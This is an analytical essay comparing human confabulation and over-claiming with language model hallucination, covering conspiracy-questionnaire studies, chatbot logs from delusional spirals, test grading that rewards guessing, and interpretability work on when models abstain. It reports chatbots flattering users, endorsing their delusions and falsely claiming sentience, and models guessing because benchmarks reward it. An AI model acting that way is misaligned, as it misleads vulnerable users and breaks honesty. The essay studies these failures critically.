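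Reasoning models can also commit themselves too early. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 89% of 484 wrong answers to maths problems as early mistakes that the model never recovered from. The share was 93% for the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. These figures cover only wrong final answers, so they leave out cases in which a model noticed its mistake and recovered, and they don't measure how often reasoning fails.

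*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Errors often began early and spread through steps that each made sense given the one before. Sometimes the model could still reach the right answer from the same point. A coherent chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence that its starting point was right. The models in these reasoning tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect could be weaker in the best models of late 2026.

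### Conspiracy questionnaires

Conspiracy theories are coherent stories too, and a model could favour them without making an earlier mistake. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave four open models (Gemma 3 27B, a version of it without safeguards, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small 24B) 126 statements from questionnaires that measure conspiracy beliefs in people. Each model rated one statement at a time from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) and then justified its rating.

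With no further instructions, the models averaged 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 2.2 for beliefs about UFOs. Statements about secret powers and mistrust of science scored near neutral or lower. Qwen3 was the most sceptical, and the version of Gemma without safeguards agreed most. Corso and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to reject specific, well-known theories more than general suspicion.

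They also compared five statements with results from an earlier study of people, converted to the same scale.

| Statement (shortened) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 2.56 | 3.0 |
| Secret organisations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
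| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.8 |

The score of 3.8 for hidden truth is less alarming than it may seem, because someone can agree that the public never hears about many important events without believing in any plot, and people scored slightly higher than the models. The last statement is more worrying, because the models scored almost a point higher than people on it. This fits the stories about suspicious timing, in which Mai and colleagues' models also drew more of a connection than people did. But this is only one statement, and the models' average has a margin of error of half a point.

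In another experiment, Corso and colleagues added a list of beliefs from one group of statements to the prompt. The list might include "The public is misled in order to hide great evil". They then asked for ratings of statements from the other groups. Average agreement rose above 4.5 for every group, including UFOs.

This resembles the system of mutually supporting beliefs that Goertzel proposed in people, but the prompt described a survey participant and asked the model to predict that person's answers. Even the simplest prompt in the study began with "Predict an answer". A participant who thinks the government secretly murders people probably holds other conspiracy beliefs, so a high rating is a sensible forecast. A model could make that forecast without giving those beliefs any weight itself.

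The control questions also point to role-play. In people, actively open-minded thinking tends to go with less conspiracy belief, so a faithful copy of a conspiracy believer should score lower on it. The models' scores rose slightly instead. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models associate alternative explanations with an open mind. Many believers may see themselves as open-minded, in which case the models copied their self-image rather than their psychology. Answers to a set of unrelated questions barely changed, so the models weren't just agreeing with everything.

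A third experiment used 160 descriptions of people who varied in age, sex, race, wealth and political party. The descriptions moved the models' answers towards neutral, so the models agreed more with the theories they had previously rejected. They predicted the most conspiracy belief for older, poorer, non-white, Republican men. Some of this matches surveys, but the surveys Corso and colleagues cite find either more conspiracy belief among younger people or no link with age, so the models seem to have drawn partly on a stereotype.

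To find out whether a model's conspiracy beliefs support each other, researchers would have to test the model without involving a survey participant. They could give it evidence for one plot, ask it to estimate the probability of several unrelated plots, and check whether those estimates rise by more than the evidence justifies.

### Repeating popular falsehoods

A model can also repeat a false story because people often tell it. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested this in 2021 with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Chakrabarti notes that larger models scored lower because they imitated human misconceptions.

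This is the clearest case of models inheriting errors from people. The larger models were better at learning what people write, including people's mistakes. If weak reasoning had caused the errors, larger models should have made fewer of them. By de Boer and colleagues' rule, a model that repeats mistakes it learned from people is misinformed rather than confabulating.

The 2021 scores are weak evidence about current models, because developers had not yet begun to train chatbots routinely on human feedback. A high score on TruthfulQA today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for five years and a model may have learned the correct answers without becoming better at resisting misconceptions. Questions about misconceptions that have spread more recently would be a fairer test.

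### Building a false theory together

In a long conversation, a person and a chatbot can develop a false theory that neither would have produced alone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 people had worked on pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel.

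The researchers used a language model to label each side's messages separately, and its labels matched the human majority 78% of the time. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (overly agreeable or flattering). In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it falsely presented itself as sentient.

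In one exchange, the user contributed an idea and the chatbot told them it was important. The user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

Users can also carry a theory from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept revising it. This in effect gave the chatbot a memory, but the chatbot presented the result as a discovery, claiming that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

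These logs can't show that chatbots cause delusions. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, and there was no comparison group of people who had similar conversations without harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical article, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that the chatbots are the cause.

The model's side of the conversation is easier to measure. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from these logs to newer and older models. Each model received a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The researchers then returned to the original conversation for the following message, so every model received the same user messages. They counted a reply as delusional if it endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience or abilities the model didn't have, or took up themes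 such as AI awakening.

| Model | Delusional replies |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

The choice of model makes a large difference, since the rate varied from 11% to 70% across models with the user's messages held constant. The 86% can't be fairly compared with these rates, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o's rate fell to 50% in the replay, partly because of that selection and perhaps also because the replay left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions.

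More reasoning hardly helped, lowering GPT-5.4's rate by 2.6 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In one case, a Qwen3.5 model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that it was alive within the story. Role-play may also explain Corso and colleagues' results, but that wouldn't protect a user who believes what the model says.

Delusional replies became more common in longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, every 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about 4 points, even after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the earlier replies had been delusional. GPT-5.4 hadn't written any of those replies, so a model can continue a story that another model began. But the added messages came from both the user and the original chatbot, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. A replay also can't show how the user would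 have reacted to a more sceptical answer.

Scoring one reply at a time can also miss a person getting worse over the whole conversation, because each reply may look harmless, as *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out. Single replies can be hard to judge as well. In Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues' *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater first thought GPT-5 was reinforcing a delusion because its language was so elaborate, then noticed that it was repeating the same content. Another found that GPT-5 had both corrected and encouraged the user in a single sentence.

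A user may need to contribute only a hint for a false theory to grow. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Even this ideal user could spiral into a false belief, including when the chatbot stated only facts.

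Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that officials planned a bridge collapse. Of ten relevant facts, all true, five each double the odds of a plot and five each halve them, so anyone who hears all ten should stay at 10%. But the person mentions a suspicion, and an agreeable chatbot reports only the five facts that support it. The person's odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a 78% chance. The person has reasoned correctly about each fact but hasn't allowed for the ones the chatbot left out.

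In Chandra and colleagues' model, warning users about sycophancy reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them. A chatbot that kept to the facts misled warned users even more than one that made things up, presumably because they could discount inventions but not facts. A chatbot that never hallucinated could therefore still help someone build a false theory.

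## Do people and models over-claim because false alarms cost them little?

Low penalties for false alarms partly explain why people and models over-claim. When a false alarm has milder consequences than a miss, over-claiming can be the best policy for either. The incentive is easy to document for language models, because people wrote the grading rules. For humans, researchers have mostly assumed how much harm each kind of error does, and some of the bias remains even when over-claiming leaves people worse off.

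### Snakes and sticks

Error management theory applies signal detection theory to evolution. According to the theory, if one kind of error has regularly done more harm than the other, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful error. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. In the example, one in ten such things is a snake and the rest are sticks. The animal loses 1 unit by moving away from a stick and up to 50 by staying near a snake.

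Suppose staying near a snake harms an animal 10 times as much as moving away needlessly. The odds of a snake start at 1 to 9, and the animal multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of what it sees. Moving away is worthwhile when 10 times the updated odds exceeds 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio is above 0.9.

| Cost of missing a snake | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of a snake at that point |
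|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2% |

Haselton and Nettle give 0.82 for the middle row, but their formula yields 0.90 if the two correct outcomes are equally good. In the last row, the animal should move even when what it sees fits a stick five times better than it fits a snake. For sightings at that threshold, it would flee from 50 sticks for every snake, and escaping the one snake would just make up for the 50 false alarms.

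The theory also predicts caution when false alarms do more harm than misses. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man would stay to help raise a child. If 60% of men would, and being deserted does six times as much harm as turning away a committed man, she should wait for evidence that is four times as likely from a committed man as from a deserter.

The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko applied similar reasoning to superstition in 2009. Suppose an animal can't tell a rustle made by a predator from one made by the wind. If 2% of rustles come from predators, and running loses the animal 1 point but gains it 100 when there is a predator, then running from every rustle gains an average of 2 points per rustle and loses 1. The animal therefore treats even the wind as a sign of danger, because the occasional escape outweighs the needless runs.

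Some evidence fits the theory. John Neuhoff found that people judge a sound growing louder to be approaching faster than a matching sound growing quieter is moving away. It is safer to be ready too early than too late. Johnson (2013) goes further and calls such biases "a general feature of life".

### Acting on a possibility without believing it

The consequences of errors can explain why someone acts without explaining what they believe. Suppose a hiker steps back whenever they think the chance of a snake is above 2%, and they correctly put the chance at 3%. They will step back every time, even though there is no snake 97% of the time, and they will never believe there is one. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by counting "behaving or reasoning as if" something were true as believing it.

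A person with accurate beliefs can avoid the more harmful error by requiring less evidence before acting. Likewise, when a sound is approaching, the best policy is to estimate its arrival time correctly and get ready early. McKay and Efferson conclude that a biased belief is an advantage only if something prevents accurate ones, for example if the brain circuits needed to form them would use too much energy. They say that earlier accounts of the theory left out this assumption.

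If false alarms do little harm, that helps explain why people take precautions, but it is a weaker explanation of why they believe conspiracy theories. Someone can cover a laptop camera in case officials are watching without believing that they are.

Another weakness is that researchers have rarely measured how bad each kind of error is. Saying yes at a likelihood ratio of 0.5 is ideal if patterns are rare and misses are far worse than false alarms, but also if patterns are present half the time and a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who can choose both the base rate and the relative harm of the errors after seeing the behaviour can justify almost any criterion. Haselton and Nettle call their base rates arbitrary and use them only to show which way the bias should run.

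### Walkers in the noise

*Religion and Morality* describes an influential use of the theory. For our ancestors, mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was more dangerous than the reverse, so evolution may have given people a "hyperactive" detector that finds agents where there are none, as when people see faces in the clouds. Such a detector should be especially prone to false alarms when the view is poor.

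Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, found a shift in the other direction. They showed 74 people short animations of moving dots. Half of the animations contained a walking human figure, hidden among 24 to 192 extra dots. With more extra dots, people were more inclined to say there was no walker.

Expectations also moved the criterion. Some participants had heard that 75% of the animations contained a walker and others that 25% did, and those expecting more walkers said yes more often. The difference between the groups was largest when the animations had the most extra dots. Belief in the supernatural did not by itself predict a readiness to say yes.

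The experiment is good evidence against a detector that always errs towards yes under poor conditions, but weaker evidence against error management in general. Missing a walker on a screen does no harm, so an observer who adjusts to the consequences of errors would have had no reason to err towards yes in the laboratory.

### Betting on the wrong machine

Many studies of pattern perception can't show whether the bias persists when it leads to worse payoffs, because no bet on a truly random sequence is better than any other. A person who expects a streak of heads will win half the time, as will someone who expects heads and tails to alternate. McKay and Efferson therefore asked for experiments in which accurate and biased beliefs would lead to different choices with different payoffs.

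Scheibehenne, Wilke and Todd, in *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, ran an experiment with 238 students. Each student repeatedly chose one of two on-screen slot machines and bet on its next symbol. One machine was random and the other was partly predictable. For about half of the students, the predictable machine tended to alternate between its two symbols.

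When the symbol changed 60% or 70% of the time, a student who always bet on a change would win 60% or 70% of the bets, compared with 50% on the random machine. But on average, students in these two groups chose the random machine slightly more often. When students with the 60% machine used it, they bet on a change only 39% of the time. Students generally preferred the alternating machine only when the symbol changed 80% of the time. Students whose predictable machine produced streaks chose it for 70% of their bets.

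The players had plenty of opportunity to learn. They had been told that one machine was faulty and might produce streaks or alternate, they could see its last 21 symbols, and they got feedback after each of 250 bets. The stakes were low, though, since only the two best players won money ($50 each).

Unequal payoffs can't explain this bias, because on both machines a correct bet earned one token and a wrong one earned nothing. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that it comes from an expectation suited to a world in which food grows in clumps, so that someone who finds berries on one bush should look at the next. On that account, the students erred because they expected the wrong kind of pattern, not because their criterion was too low for the payoffs.

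### Facts that appear once

Language models also have a source of error that arises during their main training, before anyone rewards or punishes an answer, so it doesn't depend on how false alarms are penalized. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) show that a model which predicts text well should sometimes invent facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

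Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday or when an obscure person was born. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences giving someone's birthday, and 200 of them are each about a person whom none of the others mention. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how often another sentence from the same source would be about someone new. The estimate is the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once, which here is 20%.

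A calibrated model should therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that it has not seen. But it has no way to tell which of those are true. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. When the model generates text from its own probabilities, about one birthday in five will be invented. In simplified form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

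The corrections are small when the training set is large and false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

Pre-training pushes models towards calibration because the average penalty per token falls when probabilities match frequencies. If a model gives too much probability to a class of statements, lowering that probability would reduce the penalty. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model's confidence matched its accuracy well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning.

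The result doesn't explain why a model would make up false details about things that appear many times in its training text, or get arithmetic wrong. Kalai and Vempala point out that most academic papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so the theory doesn't explain the best-known hallucinations, references to papers that don't exist. They suggest that a model may invent these references because it doesn't have enough capacity to store every title.

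Experiments agree with the theory's general direction. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training text, and reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. But a "rare" concept can appear dozens of times in the training text, and the theory sets no minimum error rate for concepts that appear that often.

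### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general. They compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are false ones picked at random.

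Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 arises because valid and false statements each make up half of the test. If the model wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements, that adds 5 percentage points to its error rate on the test. But each accepted falsehood has a probability above the cutoff, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. If the model wrongly rejects valid statements, it has given them too little probability. In a calibrated model, that missing probability goes to other statements below the cutoff, and nearly all of those are false.

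The birthday example shows how the bound works. Half of the test consists of valid responses, and 20% of that half, or 10% of the whole test, concerns people absent from the model's training data. Since the model can't pick out the true date among 365, its best policy is to reject every date for these people, which makes it wrong on that 10%. Doubling this gives 20%. Each person has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the next term subtracts about half a percentage point. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get about 19.5% of birthdays wrong.

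The full theorem for arbitrary facts also subtracts an allowance for chance. With a million training examples, the allowance is about 12 percentage points, which leaves a guaranteed minimum error rate of 8%. With 100 million examples, the allowance falls to 1.5 points and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The main training doesn't produce anything like this because such a system would be terrible at predicting ordinary text, but later training can.

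Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, arguing in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every model must make errors. They number all possible models and questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The proof doesn't show how common errors are, and it defines correct answers by their difference from the models' answers, not by facts about the world. Mohsin and colleagues also argue from questions that no computer program can always answer correctly, such as whether another program will ever stop. But that proof requires the model to say yes or no, and a model that can decline to answer doesn't have to assert anything false.

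### Full marks for guessing

Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but they still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers and researchers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

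If a test gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, on subjects from mathematics to software repair, and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but it may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

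Students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff in essays for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues note that people also learn outside school that making things up can be embarrassing, whereas models are "always in 'test-taking' mode".

Models sometimes guess even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

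Human raters can create a similar incentive. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on human feedback as a separate source of hallucination, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. They may therefore score a confident answer they like above an honest admission of doubt.

The argument about grading is convincing as an account of incentives, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it by training the same model under different grading rules. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and a developer can reward honesty in its own training even if public tests reward guessing, though low scores on those tests might hurt its sales.

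### When an answer is worth the risk

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. Someone with a chance p of being right can expect:

p − k × (1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above 0 only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner should therefore set k to t ÷ (1 − t).

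| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first three cases and decline in the last.

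Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues want questions to state the threshold because different purposes call for different levels of caution. One model can then do best for every purpose by answering more freely when the penalty for errors is small. They also want the rule added to the main tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the others still rewarded guessing.

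Alongside the paper, OpenAI published figures that show how much the scoring matters. They compare two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

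o4-mini looks slightly better under ordinary grading. It answered 51 more questions per hundred but got only two more right. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the more cautious model doesn't always score higher. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, uses that penalty in its AA-Omniscience test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025 with 53% of its answers correct. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining. It still ranked first because it answered enough more questions correctly than its rivals to offset the penalties. With a penalty of 3, it would have scored about −70 out of 100.

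Both sets of figures are about a year old, so they are better evidence about scoring than about how often the best models of late 2026 guess. Liu's experiment with research agents is more recent. The added instruction set a standard of evidence rather than a penalty for errors, but Claude Opus 5.5's response to it shows that a current model's criterion can change a lot without retraining.

### Errors that a penalty won't fix

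Penalizing wrong answers makes a model more cautious, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Under a rule to answer only when confidence is above 90%, a model with 95% confidence in a falsehood should still state it. How well the rule works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and reinforcement learning made that match worse in GPT-4.

Some errors concern questions the model could have answered correctly. The snowballing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are the clearest case, and Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler one. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The models process tokens, not single letters, so counting letters takes an extra step, which V3 skipped. Better reasoning corrects this error,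 while a penalty for wrong answers would at best have made V3 decline to answer.

Search helps for a similar reason, because it supplies missing facts. But when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

The scoring rule is also crude. It treats a date that is off by a day the same as one that is off by a century, and a biography with one false detail the same as one that is entirely invented. It also doesn't reward useful ways of expressing doubt, such as answering "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day.

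### The same rule for snakes and exams

The snake rule and the exam rule are the same equation. An animal should flee when the chance of a snake is above 1 ÷ (1 + z), where a miss is z times as bad as a false alarm. A model should answer when its chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the credit for a right one. The two thresholds are equal when k = 1 ÷ z. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the equivalent exam gives 1 point for a right answer and takes off 0.02 for a wrong one. Ordinary grading takes off nothing, so it encourages false alarms even more than the most extreme case in Haselton and Nettle's snake example.

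McKay and Efferson's objection also applies to models. A hiker can step back without believing there is a snake, and a model can state a birthday as fact while assigning it a low probability. The response doesn't prove that the internal estimate was wrong in either case. This makes a model's over-claiming easier to correct than a false belief, provided that the low estimate exists and can be used.

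People and models face a similar problem with similar rewards, but that doesn't show that they reach their answers by the same internal steps. The rewards also have different origins. Evolution and experience set a person's criterion over a long time, while developers choose how to grade a model and can change the rule before the next round of training.

Unequal penalties for errors don't fully explain why people and models over-claim. The students at the slot machines expected streaks even though both kinds of error carried the same penalty, and a pretrained model invents birthdays before anyone has graded its answers. In both cases, expectations formed in one setting cause errors in another.

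A direct comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar questions, vary the penalty for wrong answers, and check whether both stop answering below the confidence level given by the rule. People may well adjust too little, as Müller and Hartmann's participants did when the share of real images changed.

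## What fails when a made-up answer passes as knowledge?

A made-up answer passes as knowledge when a plausible candidate comes up and no check rejects it. This describes both patients who confabulate and language models that answer questions they should decline, but the checks seem to fail in different ways. According to the leading account, the check in patients fails very early, before they are aware of what they are remembering. Small open models often contain information indicating that a question has no answer, but they answer it anyway.

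### Patients who mistake the past for the present

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described memory confabulation more than a century ago, in patients with severe amnesia, many of them malnourished alcoholics. Doctors now see it most often after a burst artery at the front of the brain, a head injury or encephalitis. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist hospitalized after such a rupture. She was convinced she worked there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with encephalitis searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court.

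Both women were acting on old habits, which is typical. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that fewer than 5% of the confabulations in their studies were bizarre. For example, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, which kept her home from school until her mother called the doctor. Her story sounds ordinary to a listener who doesn't know her age.

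Schnider attributes such cases to the loss of a filter that normally marks memories as irrelevant to the present. His test uses a long series of pictures, some of which repeat. In the first run, people can spot the repeats because they look familiar. In the second run, the same pictures return, so everything looks familiar, and people must say which ones have already appeared in that run. Healthy people find this easy. Patients who confuse past and present make many more false alarms in the second run, even after a break of up to an hour. As they regain the ability to do the test, their confabulations stop.

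Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that this filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, while recognition comes at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain decides whether a memory belongs to the present before the person recognises what it is. He hasn't recorded this step failing in patients, so he infers the failure from their false alarms.

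Morris Moscovitch, Asaf Gilboa and others in Toronto proposed that checking can fail in two places. An early, unconscious process may give an irrelevant memory a feeling of rightness, or a later, deliberate search and verification may fail (summarised by Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017, in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*). In the philosopher William Hirstein's similar two-stage view, a faulty memory or perception arises and the brain then fails to reject it. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* applies this view to patients who misidentify people or places. They have one fault in the system that recognises faces or places and another in the right prefrontal cortex.

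Triviño and colleagues' own trial provides some evidence about which stage fails. In the treatment, confabulating patients learned short lists, recalled them and heard which answers were wrong. Ten of the twenty patients started at once. The other ten first spent three weeks on a waiting list, and five of them left hospital before they could complete the treatment. After nine sessions, the treated patients confabulated less and remembered more, while patients on the waiting list did not improve as they waited. Triviño and colleagues infer that late checking still worked, because the patients could use the feedback, and that the fault lay earlier. But the feedback could also have strengthened a weak late check. The trial was small, and the researchers assigned patients by order of arrival and later by where they lived, not at random.

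Researchers also disagree about where the damage is. Schnider says that every patient with limited damage who acted on confabulations had an injury to the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, or to areas directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 damaged areas, but they include milder forms of confabulation, such as false answers given only when someone asks a question. They also argue that the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, must be at least partly intact for a person to confabulate. Schnider rejects this because some of his patients had extensive hippocampal damage.

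### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a comparable check inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They began with a name the model didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. Haiku wrote "pickleball" when it continued a sentence about which sport Batkin plays. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku's reply was an apology that it couldn't find a record of him.

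The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active when Haiku declines to answer. Any question in chat format activates them, so Haiku declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku then outputs "basketball".

Steering experiments supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

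The same mechanism can explain a natural error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku also declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The check apparently depended on whether the name was familiar, not on whether Haiku could recall a paper by that person.

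Schnider's patients make a similar mistake in the second run of his test. The pictures are familiar, but familiarity no longer shows that a picture has already appeared in that run. In both cases, a usually reliable signal indicates something slightly different from what was asked.

But the defaults are opposite. Schnider's filter treats a memory as current unless a signal marks it as irrelevant, so a patient without that signal would accept every memory. Haiku declines to answer unless a signal of familiarity overrides the refusal, so without that signal it would decline every question.

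The evidence for Haiku's mechanism is also incomplete. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose to present cases where their method worked, and the Karpathy case is their only detailed example of a natural hallucination.

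### Does the correction come too late?

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general mechanism in ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used answerable questions alongside questions from the same sets that had no definite answer, asked about passages that didn't contain the answer, or required multiple steps but lacked a supporting document.

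Before writing anything, a model gives each possible next token a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tokens into those that begin an expression of ignorance, such as "Unsure", and all the others, and defined:

margin = highest score among answering tokens − highest score among abstaining tokens

A positive margin means that the model's top answering token is more probable than its top abstaining token. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

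Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one would have the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

The margin is also a sum, because each part of the model adds something to a running total:

margin = starting value + contribution of part 1 + contribution of part 2 + …

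The parts are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and larger blocks that process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues gave each part a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and trained the dials to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials toward 1 and, separately, toward 0. The parts that mattered were those whose dials resisted, and they form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, which typically contains about 5% of a model's parts.

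Parts of the model that promote answering tend to come earlier than parts that promote abstaining. The running total of their contributions usually rose towards answering through the first 80% of the layers. When the model correctly declined, the total then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model has signals to decline, but that they are too weak to overturn the earlier push to answer.

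The effects of strengthening these parts complicate that conclusion. The table gives averages for the ten models on the test questions, with the parts amplified up to three times.

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 30% | 32% |
| Answer-promoting parts amplified | 42% | 21% |
| Abstention-promoting parts amplified | 20% | 42% |

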